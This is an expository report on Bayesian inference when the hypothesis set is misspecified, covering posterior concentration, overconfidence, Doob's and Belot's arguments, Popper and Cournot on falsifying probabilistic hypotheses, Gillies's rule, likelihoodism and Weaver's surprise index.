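# Telling a wrong set of hypotheses from an improbable run of data in Bayesian updating

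## What happens to Bayesian updating when every hypothesis in the set is wrong?

In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a list of competing hypotheses, gives them probabilities that add up to one, and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. The list may leave out the process that really produced the data. If the data fit badly with every hypothesis on the list, either the list is wrong or one of the hypotheses is true and something improbable happened. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probabilities, can't distinguish between these two explanations, as an example with a few coin flips shows.

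### The rule and what cancels out of it

Suppose that somebody allows two hypotheses about a coin: it is fair, or it lands heads three times in four. These make up the hypothesis set, which statisticians also call the model or the hypothesis class. The probabilities that the person gives them before seeing any flips are the prior, say one half each. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails, heads. A fair coin yields exactly that sequence with probability 1/16, or 0.0625. The biased coin yields it with probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4, about 0.105. Each of these numbers is a likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data observed. Bayes' rule multiplies every prior probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the sum of the products:

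P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D), where P(D) is the sum of P(h) × P(D | h) over all the hypotheses

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". In the example, P(D) is 0.084. The posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the data, is 0.37 for the fair coin and 0.63 for the biased one. It becomes the prior for the next flip.

Because P(D) is the same number for every hypothesis, it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

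P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)]

The posterior only compares the hypotheses in the set with one another, because the data affect it only through ratios of likelihoods. If the coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, the probability of that run is 2^−100 for a fair coin and 4^−100 for the heads-biased coin. The posterior probability of "fair" is then within 10^−30 of one. An observer would conclude that the coin has two tails, but that hypothesis was not in the set, and the posterior for "fair" is close to one, as it would be after a typical run from a fair coin.

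*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives a starker example. Under one hypothesis, the chance of success on each trial is a fixed value, such as one in ten. Under the other, the chance is lower, and all lower values are equally credible. Suppose every trial succeeds. The probability of n successes is 0.1^n under the first hypothesis and, averaged over the possible values, 0.1^n / (n + 1) under the second. The data therefore favour the first hypothesis by n + 1 to one, whatever the fixed value. After 99 straight successes, someone who started with even odds would have odds of 100 to one in favour of a one-in-ten chance of success.

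### A wrong set and a badly weighted one

The term "misspecified prior" can refer to two different problems. The process that produced the data may be missing from the set of hypotheses, or the set may contain it but the prior gave it and its neighbours very little probability. Statisticians call the second problem prior-data conflict. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, uses "misspecified" only for the first problem, and this report does the same from here on.

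More data can correct a prior that gives the true hypothesis too little probability, but not one that leaves it out. Suppose a person considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, and favours 1/4 by a million to one when the truth is 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three, so thirteen more heads than tails are enough to outweigh the prior. That takes about 26 flips on average. If the coin is fair, no number of flips will lead the person to the truth, because neither hypothesis is right. Jewson makes the same point about models with a fixed number of parameters: the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally doesn't help if the model is wrong.

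José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named these situations in a 1994 textbook on Bayesian theory. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), a problem in their scheme is M-closed if the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is. It is M-open if people know that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. The M-complete case lies between the two: a true model exists and someone can conceive of it, but it is left off the list. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open, and Jewson uses M-open for any updating with a model known to be wrong.

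Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, concede that a statistician might one day write down a model with every systematic influence in its correct form. They have never seen this happen, and in social science they have never seen anything close. They say a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now used in social science. If they are right, problems are normally M-open rather than M-closed.

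### Two coins

An observer watches a coin that always alternates between heads and tails. The observer considers only hypotheses in which the flips are independent, one for every possible probability of heads, p, between 0 and 1, all equally credible at the start. Under each hypothesis, a sequence with h heads and t tails has likelihood p^h(1 − p)^t. This likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the flips, so the alternation has no effect on the update.

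After 100 flips there are 50 heads. *Marginal Likelihoods in Phylogenetics*, a review of methods from evolutionary biology, gives the posterior for that count as Beta(51, 51), a bell-shaped curve centred on one half. Its standard deviation is about 0.05, and after 10,000 flips it shrinks to 0.005. The observer grows more certain that the coin is fair and keeps forecasting close to 50-50. After each head, heads are one ahead in the count, so the forecast leans slightly towards heads (0.505 after 99 flips), but the next flip is always tails.

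When every hypothesis in the set is wrong, Bayesian updating can still make an observer nearly certain of one of them, even if none fits better than the others. Suppose a coin is fair, but the set holds only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/4 and that it has probability 3/4, with even prior odds. The posterior odds in favour of 3/4 are then 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. In 10,000 flips, that difference has a standard deviation of 100, and a lead of 100 gives odds of about 5 × 10^47 to one for the hypothesis that favours the side that is ahead. The median lead is about 67, which gives odds of about 10^32 to one. Only about one run in 25 leaves both hypotheses with a posterior above one per cent. If the experiment is repeated, the observer is about as likely to become nearly certain of the other hypothesis as of the same one.

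In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied the same design with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 and computed how often the posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 when the coin is fair.

| Flips | Share of runs with a moderate posterior |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

The data contain no information for or against either hypothesis, and yet the more of them there are, the surer the observer becomes.

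*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen 2017) argues that this is a defect. When two false models are equally far from the truth, a good method should leave each with a probability near one half, or at least make strong support for either rarer as data accumulate. Autzen's own case is less extreme than the one above. A fair coin is flipped, and the rival hypotheses are "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", each spread evenly over all the biases on its side. As the flips mount up, the posterior of "biased towards heads" behaves like a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so one long experiment in ten ends with more than 0.9 on that false hypothesis, and another one in ten with more than 0.9 on the opposite one. Meanwhile, the same observer's posterior for the bias itself correctly closes in on one half, so the same state of belief gives a sound estimate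 of the bias but a worthless answer about which way the coin leans.

Bayes' rule still gives the right odds, 10^48 to one, for somebody who knows that the coin must be one or the other. It is a mistake to read those odds as support for the winning hypothesis on its own. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips, the exact sequence is more than 10^600 times less probable under the winning hypothesis than under a fair coin, and no posterior over the two hypotheses can be used to detect this.

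Biologists who work out family trees of species from genetic sequences get posterior probabilities of 100 per cent so often that they commonly report only the lower ones. Yang and Zhu recall that the first Bayesian calculation of this kind, for the great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genome. Different evolutionary models sometimes yield conflicting trees from the same data, each with near-certainty. Yang and Zhu suspect that a major cause is that the competing hypotheses are nearly equally wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern in high-profile applications from economics and neuroscience, where a moderate change in the sample can move the whole posterior from one model to another.

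### Where the posterior settles

A general result covers both coins. It needs a measure of how bad a hypothesis is. Take the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened, and then minus the logarithm of it. That is the surprisal, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fair-coin forecaster pays one bit for every flip. A forecaster who uses 3/4 for heads pays 0.415 bits for a head and 2 bits for a tail, so on a fair coin the average is 1.21 bits, or 0.21 more than necessary. The average extra surprisal per observation from predicting with one distribution when another is true is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When observations may depend on one another, the definition takes a limit over ever longer runs:

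d(h) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × E[ log ( q(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₙ | h) ) ]

In this formula q is the true distribution of the data, p is the distribution under hypothesis h, and E is the average over what q produces. Write m for the smallest value of d that the set affords. Then, under some regularity conditions, the posterior behaves roughly like this, with natural logarithms throughout:

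P(h | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ P(h) × exp{ −n × (d(h) − m) }

As data accumulate, the posterior probability of every hypothesis worse than the best shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by how much worse it is. Hypotheses that tie for best do not shrink this way. The best hypothesis's distance from the truth, m, cancels just as P(D) did. If the truth is in the set, m is zero and the posterior concentrates on the truth. Otherwise, it concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth.

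The alternating coin illustrates the formula. Among independent-flip hypotheses, a bias of one half has a log loss of one bit per flip, and a bias of 0.4 has a loss of 1.029 bits. Over 1,000 flips the difference comes to 29 bits, which means the data are about 700 million times as probable under a bias of one half. The rule that heads and tails alternate would have had zero loss.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved an early version for independent observations. Berk called the region where the posterior ends up the asymptotic carrier, and showed that it may contain several points, with the posterior never settling on one. This happens when a fair coin is judged by the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4. Both have a divergence of 0.21 bits, and the lead of heads over tails is a random walk that keeps returning to zero, so the posterior keeps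 switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to sets too large to describe with a finite number of parameters, and worked out how fast the posterior converges.

Their theorem still assumed independent observations, an assumption that Shalizi (2009) dropped in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. The paper's running example is a process that emits ones in blocks of even length, separated by zeros. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a fixed number of earlier digits. All the hypotheses are wrong, because in a long enough run of ones you can't tell from the last few digits whether the count so far is odd or even. But hypotheses with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so a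 set can be wrong in this way without much harm. Shalizi's conditions relate the prior to the process that generates the data. For a misspecified set, it does not seem possible, at least with these techniques, to guarantee convergence by choosing the prior well.

These results all concern the long run, which may be very long. Yang and Zhu also compared two hypotheses about a fair coin, that its probability of heads is 0.42 and that it is 0.6. The first is nearer to one half, so it must win in the end. Yet after 1,000 flips the worse hypothesis, 0.6, has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of runs, and this still happens in more than one run in a hundred until the sample passes about 11,600 flips. The better hypothesis gains an average of only 0.011 bits per flip, so after 1,000 flips it should be about 11 bits ahead, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 17 bits. The lead grows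 in proportion to the number of flips and the standard deviation only as its square root, which is why the better hypothesis wins eventually. Until then, Yang and Zhu write, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They did not find this problem when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do.

### What "closest" is worth

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence is the one that gives the data the highest log probability on average. It can be useful even though it is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example from regression, the fitting of a curve through noisy measurements. Under their conditions, an analyst who wrongly assumes that the noise follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution will still recover the right curve as data accumulate.

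There is also evidence that the ranking can stay informative when the true hypothesis is missing. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compared several models of how a patch of cortex is wired, then repeated the comparison without the model that had generated the wiring diagram. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, mostly those similar to the missing one, and almost all the models with zero probability were those least like it. The comparison had therefore rejected the right models, but a high posterior probability did not indicate whether a model was true.

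There are no guarantees beyond that. Gelman and Shalizi point out that the closest hypothesis may have quite wrong values for the quantities of scientific interest, and may not even predict best. Divergence scores predictions by their logarithms, so someone who cares about the number of wrong guesses, or about money lost, may prefer another hypothesis. As the probability a hypothesis gives to an event falls towards zero, the event's surprisal grows towards infinity, so a few outliers can greatly change which hypothesis is closest. Jewson notes that removing one outlier can lead to very different conclusions.

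A wrong model can also misstate the uncertainty. When the model is right, a 95 per cent credible interval (a range that holds 95 per cent of the posterior) will, in large samples, contain the true value in about 95 repetitions out of 100. Jewson reviews the proof that a misspecified model loses this property. For example, suppose somebody flips a fair coin 50 times, but a clerk writes every result down twice, and the analyst treats the record as 100 independent flips. The posterior is still correctly centred on the share of heads, but it is as narrow as it would be for 100 independent flips, so the 95 per cent interval contains the true value of one half only about 80 times in 100.

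Jewson describes a reading of Bayes' rule that still holds when every hypothesis is wrong. Among all ways of distributing belief, the posterior is the one that best balances low average surprisal on the data against closeness to the prior. This reading does require the user to accept surprisal as the right measure of failure, and many of the adjusted posteriors that statisticians now propose start by changing that measure or its weight.

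### Certain of reaching the truth

Even a reasoner whose hypotheses are all wrong must be certain in advance that its posteriors will converge to the truth. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Joseph Doob proved in the middle of the twentieth century. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem for any hypothesis whose truth depends only on the full, infinite sequence of observations. The reasoner's prior gives probability one to the set of sequences on which the posterior of that hypothesis goes to one if it is true and to zero if it is false.

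The probability in Doob's theorem is the reasoner's own. Someone who allows only 1/4 and 3/4 is certain in advance that the long-run share of heads will be one of those two numbers, and on every sequence where it is, the posterior finds the right answer. But a fair coin produces sequences whose share settles at one half, and this person gives those sequences prior probability zero. The theorem still holds for them, but it does not protect them if the coin is fair. Gelman and Shalizi describe the general case, in which the truth lies outside the prior's support. The reasoner still believes that the theorem applies, and gives zero probability to the data on which it will fail.

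The philosopher Gordon Belot turned this into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. His argument in *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) does not require a misspecified set of hypotheses. In his example, an observer sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Any finite beginning fits some periodic strings and some non-periodic ones. A prior is open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some further digits would bring the probability of "periodic" to one half or more and others would bring it below one half. An adversary can therefore choose digits that raise the probability to at least one half, then digits that lower it again, and so on forever, so that the probability never settles.

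Belot proves that an open-minded prior fails on typical strings, in the topological sense that the exceptions form a meagre set (a standard notion of negligible size). Yet the prior gives probability zero to the set of all strings on which it fails. A person may know that every available prior has infinitely many strings that would defeat it, choose a prior anyway, and want to keep some small probability that the data will be such a string. Coherence forbids this, so Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

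Belot expects two replies from Bayesians. One is to dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. But observation eventually rules out each false string in this problem, so the comparison fails. The other is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot responds with the example of a physical system that is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way. It is hard to see why reason should require that some finite record settle for good which it is.

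Others have attacked the argument's topological standard of size. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* proves that in a topologically typical string, the running share of ones forever swings back and forth, towards zero and then towards one. Gong and colleagues observe that a reasoner who gave probability one to every topologically typical set would have to be certain beforehand that the string behaves this way. This is a strange requirement for modesty, and it weakens the claim that a topologically large set of failures deserves some probability.

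Some Bayesians instead give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Doob's theorem depends on this rule, and without it a reasoner may give a positive probability to failing to converge on the truth. Gong and colleagues doubt that this makes the reasoner usefully modest. In the cases they examine, such a reasoner can become certain of a false hypothesis and be unable to tell this from becoming certain of a true one. It then makes every later decision as though the chance of error it had admitted were zero.

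The reply that most reduces the problem, from *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), is that Belot's worry largely disappears when we consider learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This seems right for the periodic string, since no finite record could settle whether it is periodic for anybody, Bayesian or not. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) even proposes a nonstandard theory of probability to express the point properly.

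Someone with a misspecified set of hypotheses can get ordinary questions wrong at finite sample sizes. For example, a person who allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as a coin's probability of heads will put the probability of getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads in 10,000 flips below 10^−570. A fair coin does this about 95% of the time. When such a record arrives, Bayes' rule divides by its tiny probability under the person's hypotheses and still returns a posterior that adds up to one.

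## Can data refute a hypothesis that gives nothing probability zero?

A single head refutes the hypothesis that a coin has two tails, because that hypothesis gave heads probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies its prior by zero, and its probability stays zero whatever the later flips are. By contrast, the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4 each give every finite sequence of flips some positive probability, so even a record that is extremely improbable under both contradicts neither. Whether such a record can still justify calling them false is an old problem in the philosophy of science.

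### Popper's difficulty

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his favourite example, the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun shifts the light of distant stars. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different shifts, so at least one had to be wrong.

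Popper (1959) admitted in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the book that set out his falsifiability criterion, that probability statements do not fit it. Suppose that a coin thought to be fair lands heads every time. In practice, everyone will stop believing that it is fair. But a long run of heads is only improbable for a fair coin, and is to be expected if somebody flips the coin for long enough. Pointing out that such runs come too often doesn't help, because many deviant runs put together are just one longer deviant run, which also has a positive probability. Only an infinite sequence could contradict the hypothesis.

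The fair-coin hypothesis implies that tails will turn up eventually, but not by any particular toss, so the first tail could still come after a thousand heads.

Popper saw that this leaves room for an "explanation" of anything at all. If particles move at random, there is a minute probability that, in some region and for some period, they all move as the law of gravity requires. If the world lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur, and perhaps we live in one. This extreme form of the appeal to bad luck can account for any other regularity in the same way, and Popper dismissed it as metaphysics.

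### A decision not to believe in accidents

Since logic could not rule out such stories, Popper proposed to do so by adopting a rule of method that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The rule allows for improbable events. The molecules of a gas might for a moment all withdraw into one half of their container, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never tell whether it had been real or a mistake in the observation. The rule forbids deviations that people can predict and reproduce, such as a surplus of heads that returns whenever somebody repeats the experiment.

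The rule needs a threshold for how improbable is too improbable. Popper argued that in physics the exact threshold hardly matters, because the numbers are so large. Suppose a fair coin is flipped 10^20 times, roughly the number of molecules in four cubic centimetres of air. If an observer neglects outcomes with a total probability of one in a thousand, the share of heads must lie within 1.6 × 10^−10 of one half. Neglecting only one in a trillion widens the margin to 3.6 × 10^−10. No instrument for measuring gas pressure could detect the difference.

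With 100 flips, an observer who sets the threshold at one in a thousand tolerates anything from 34 to 66 heads, and one who sets it at one in a million tolerates anything from 26 to 74. So 70 heads falsifies the hypothesis under the first threshold but not the second. Popper later conceded that cases other than his extreme one call for very subtle statistical methods.

He also had little to offer where nobody can repeat the experiment, as with the genetic record of the great apes. Even where repetition is possible, it does not remove the logical difficulty, since two runs of 100 flips amount to one run of 200. But it lets the observer say beforehand what to look for, so a surplus of heads noticed in the first run becomes a prediction for the second.

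### Cournot's principle

The requirement to name the event beforehand belongs to an older tradition, whose history Shafer (2006) traces in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*. Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. The French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that probability theory has a bearing on the world only through this principle. In the 1920s, Paul Lévy argued that the mathematics of probability can start from equally likely cases, but a model has practical meaning only because it excludes some events as too unlikely.

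The principle needs the words "singled out in advance" because every particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, and one of them has to occur. If somebody writes a sequence down first and the coin then produces it, few people will attribute the match to luck. Opinions differed on how small the probability must be. The naturalist Buffon treated an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain. The mathematician Émile Borel considered a probability of 10^−6 negligible on the human scale, 10^−15 on the scale of the earth and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale.

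Maurice Fréchet, who gave the principle its name, distinguished two forms. Lévy, Borel and Andrei Kolmogorov adopted the strong form, that the named event will not happen on this particular trial. Fréchet and the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov preferred the weak form, that such events happen only rarely over many trials. The weak form is much easier to believe. If a thousand people each test a true hypothesis and reject it when a one-in-a-thousand event occurs, on average one of them will be wrong. But the weak form gives a person no basis for a conclusion from the single record they have. Shafer argues that people rely on the strong form even when they estimate a probability from an observed frequency, because they assume that what usually happens has happened this time. Kolmogorov thought this reasonable only if nothing marks the case as special.

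Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, turns the principle into a criterion for matching a probability distribution to an experiment. A distribution governs an experiment if, for any number of repetitions, all the events to which it gives a high enough probability are practically certain to occur. Galvan proves that at most one distribution can meet this condition. For example, distributions that give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 cannot both govern the same coin, because over enough flips they would make non-overlapping ranges of frequencies practically certain. The proof does not establish whether every experiment has a governing distribution.

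### Gillies's rule and the band in the middle

Cournot's principle does not settle which improbable event to name. Donald Gillies, a British philosopher of science, took up the question in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971), which Popper welcomed in a later edition of his book as a most important contribution. In outline, the rule works as follows:

1. The tester derives from the hypothesis the distribution of some quantity, such as the number of heads.
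2. The tester marks off a set of possible values, the rejection region, whose total probability under the hypothesis is below a small fixed level, such as 5 per cent.
3. Each value in the region must also be improbable in comparison with the most probable value.
4. If the observed value falls in the region, the tester treats the hypothesis as falsified.

Without the third condition, the rule would be useless. Suppose someone flips a coin 10,000 times to see whether it is fair. A fair coin has about a 4.9 per cent chance of giving a count of heads at least 99 away from 5,000, and about a 4.8 per cent chance of giving a count from 4,998 to 5,003. Both sets of counts are improbable enough to serve as the rejection region, but with the second, the tester would reject fairness because the coin came out almost exactly even. One could even divide all the outcomes into sets with a probability of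 about 5 per cent each, and every possible result would then fall into a region that counts against the hypothesis. The third condition excludes the middle band, where each count is nearly as probable as 5,000 itself, while counts in the tails are at most a seventh as probable.

The journal that published the rule soon ran responses by de Maré (*A Comment on Gillies's Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, 1972) and Stephen Spielman ("On the infirmities of Gillies's rule", 1974). A more general objection, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman had already raised against Fisher, is that the choice of region is not unique. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) credits the philosopher Michael Redhead with the most dramatic version of this objection, in which competing conventions give conflicting results for every possible sample.

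For a continuous measurement, each exact value has probability zero, so the third condition must compare densities (probability per unit of the scale), which change with the scale. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the ordinary scale, the least dense 5 per cent of outcomes are those more than 1.96 from zero. On a scale that compresses the tails and stretches the middle until the density is lowest at the centre, the least dense 5 per cent are those within about 0.06 of zero. A measurement of 3 therefore falsifies the hypothesis only on the first scale, and a measurement of 0.01 falsifies it only on the second.

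Rejecting fairness for counts in the middle band can also be sensible. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails gives exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, so a test that rejects in the middle band would always catch it, while a test that rejects in the tails never would. Fisher argued in 1936 that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants were suspiciously close to the expected ratios. Which region is sensible seems to depend on what other explanations are possible.

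In Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of testing, the tester states the alternatives and picks the rejection region that is most probable if the hypothesis is false. Gillies objected that this restricts the alternatives artificially. There is also usually no single region that is best against every alternative. When testing whether a coin is fair, the best 5 per cent region against a bias towards heads is the upper tail of the number of heads, which is useless for detecting a bias towards tails.

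*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* argues that science can have refutable hypotheses without a unique convention. It defines a hypothesis as falsifiable if, for any chosen limit on error, some method keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting it below that limit at every sample size and, if it is false, rejects it with a chance approaching one as the sample grows. By this definition "the coin is fair" is falsifiable, but "the coin is biased" is not, because a bias may be too slight for any given sample to reveal.

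By this standard, the claim that the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4 is falsifiable too. One test is to flip the coin 10,000 times and reject the claim if the share of heads differs from both numbers by more than 0.02. If one of them is right, the test wrongly rejects the claim about four times in a million. If the coin is fair, the test rejects the claim practically every time. The paper also requires that a larger sample never greatly reduce the chance of a correct rejection, which some textbook tests fail to guarantee. It proves under weak assumptions that every falsifiable hypothesis remains falsifiable when this requirement is added. So a tester can reject a whole set of hypotheses with a known risk of error, although that risk is not the probability that the set is true.

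### Why modus tollens fails with probabilities

R. A. Fisher, the British statistician who developed much of modern significance testing, argued that if the data would be very improbable under a theory, then either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the theory is not true. This is correct as stated, but these are the same two explanations that we cannot distinguish by Bayes' rule. The difficulty is in justifying the conclusion that the theory is false.

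Modus tollens is a valid argument: if H is true, E will not happen; E has happened; so H is false. The probabilistic version is not valid: if H is true, E probably won't happen; E has happened; so H is probably false. *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* (Sprenger, 2013) shows this with a medical example. A test for HIV gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the person is infected, and one person in 10,000 is infected. A blood donor tests positive. If the donor is not infected, this result had a probability of only 1 per cent. But among a million donors, 100 are infected and 99 of those test positive, as do 9,999 of the uninfected. The chance that this donor is infected is therefore about 1 per cent.

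An improbable result can leave a hypothesis probable even when the hypothesis describes the mechanism that produces the data. The econometrician Aris Spanos has objected that examples like the donor's do not bear on statistical hypotheses, which describe such mechanisms, because one donor's infection is just an event within a larger model. But suppose that a jar holds 9,999 fair coins and one coin with two heads, and that somebody draws a coin at random and gets seven heads in seven flips. A fair coin does this less than 1 per cent of the time. The probability that the coin is fair is still 98.7 per cent, because the seven heads lower the odds on a fair coin only from 9,999 to one to about 78 to one. The data refute H regardless of the other probabilities only if P(E | H) is exactly zero.

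Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, judged Fisher's reasoning far more cogent than its critics had realised, but still not enough to support its conclusions. Sprenger takes two missing premises from Spielman's analysis, that the data are much more probable under some alternative than under the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis is not too credible beforehand. Bayes' rule combines these same two quantities with P(E | H), so Sprenger asks why anyone who supplies them should not become a Bayesian. A Bayesian who suspects the whole hypothesis set also has trouble supplying the probability of the data under "not H", because "not H" then includes theories that nobody has thought of, and it is unclear how probable the data are under them.

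### Evidence for one hypothesis against another

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that data are not evidence against a hypothesis just because they are improbable under it. Suppose that one ball in 100 is black in the first of two bags, and one in 10,000 in the second. Somebody picks a bag and draws a black ball. The draw was improbable if the bag was the first one, but it favours the first bag over the second by 100 to one.

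Likelihoodism holds that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under it, and that the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. Ian Hacking set out an early version in 1965, and the biostatistician Richard Royall developed it in the 1990s. The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly argues that there is no probabilistic modus tollens and that testing a hypothesis means testing it against another. Royall separates the question of what evidence the data provide from the questions of what to believe and what to do, and he uses likelihood ratios to answer only the first.

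Hacking also found a flaw in Fisher's phrase "exceptionally rare". If it means rare compared with the other possible outcomes, then a hypothesis that makes all outcomes equally probable can never fail a test. As Sprenger points out, ten heads in a row and a mixed sequence such as HTTHTTTHHH each have a probability of 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Ten heads looks exceptional only when we compare the number of heads, because the probability of getting five heads in any order is about 25 per cent. We count heads because we have a biased coin in mind, so the test already compares the fair-coin hypothesis with an alternative.

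Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and the hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 1/4 or 3/4. Under likelihoodism, the flips can favour one of these hypotheses over the other, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair over both, but there is no fact about how badly either does on its own.

This position has two problems. First, a hypothesis such as "the coin is biased towards heads" covers many biases, so it has no definite likelihood until somebody decides how to weight them. Sprenger notes that the likelihoodist then has to bring in something like a prior or fall back on ad hoc techniques. Second, a better-supported rival always exists. Whatever sequence a coin yields, the hypothesis that somebody rigged it to yield exactly that sequence gives the data probability one. Likelihoodists can accept that the data favour the rigging hypothesis and add that it was very implausible to begin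 with. But if every record favours some rival, the existence of a rival is no evidence that anything is wrong with the original hypotheses.

### Trouble without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi point out, against the likelihoodists, that scientists often see that a theory is in trouble before they have anything to replace it. Their example is Newtonian physics around 1900. One of its known failures was that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun moves round slightly faster than the theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859, but Einstein did not explain it until 1915.

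Gelman defends the general point in a blog exchange with the psychologist Danielle Navarro. In a study of state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague had assumed that redrawing electoral districts had the same effect everywhere. A graph showed a much steeper slope for the legislatures without redistricting than for those with it, so the model made no sense. They looked for a better model only after seeing this, and it gave a completely different account of the effect. Gelman assumes that every such model is false and tests it to learn where it goes wrong, which is a separate task from finding a replacement.

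Navarro replied with a case from memory research in which a rival theory seems to have mattered more than findings that fitted badly. Most theories held that people fail to recognise things because memories of different items interfere with one another. Some findings didn't fit this well, such as evidence that the length of a list may have no effect on recognition. Researchers adjusted their models to accommodate them, and questioned the whole framework only when a few people proposed that the interference comes from memories of earlier situations instead.

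The two cases are compatible if judging a theory to be in trouble is different from giving it up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Popper allowed scientists to keep a theory whose predictions have failed, as long as no rival predicts better. A mismatch between theory and data also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that there was another planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist.

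A likelihoodist could still say that astronomers did have a rival in Mercury's case, which was Newton's prediction plus 43 seconds of arc per century. It explained nothing, but it gave the observations a far higher probability than Newton's theory did. If that counts as a rival, likelihoodists can agree that scientists may detect that a theory has failed before they have a new one. They would only require that someone can first describe the data in another way, which is much easier than explaining them.

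## Which improbable data should count against a hypothesis?

Every particular run of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of 2^−100, so low probability alone can't be the sign of a mistake. Cournot's principle avoids this problem by considering only events that someone specified in advance, but people also have to judge data when nobody has done so. One of the older proposals is to compare the outcome's probability with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes.

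### Surprise relative to what was expected

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1948 that an event is surprising if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the alternatives. His example was a hand of 13 cards at bridge. There are more than 635 billion possible hands, all equally probable, so each has a probability of about 1.6 × 10^−12, yet nobody is surprised by the hand they get. *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language* (Bunescu and Uduehi, 2022) quotes his explanation that the hand is only one of many equally likely events, "some one of which was bound to happen".

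Weaver's surprise index puts a number on this:

S = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …) / pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the outcome that occurred. The sum in the numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, because it weights each possible outcome's probability by how often that outcome occurs. Cook (2024) points out in *A surprising result about surprise index* that if all outcomes are equally probable, the index is 1 however many there are. For the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, the index is close to 1 if the answer is two and very large otherwise.

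The sum was hard to calculate for the most common distributions. Weaver spent hours on it and called it "a dreadfully sticky mess". In 1951 R. M. Redheffer solved it for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events such as the telephone calls an office gets in a day. When the average count λ is large, the sum is close to 1/(2√(πλ)). If an office averages 100 calls a day, a day with 100 calls has an index of 0.7, and a day with 130 calls has an index of about 49.

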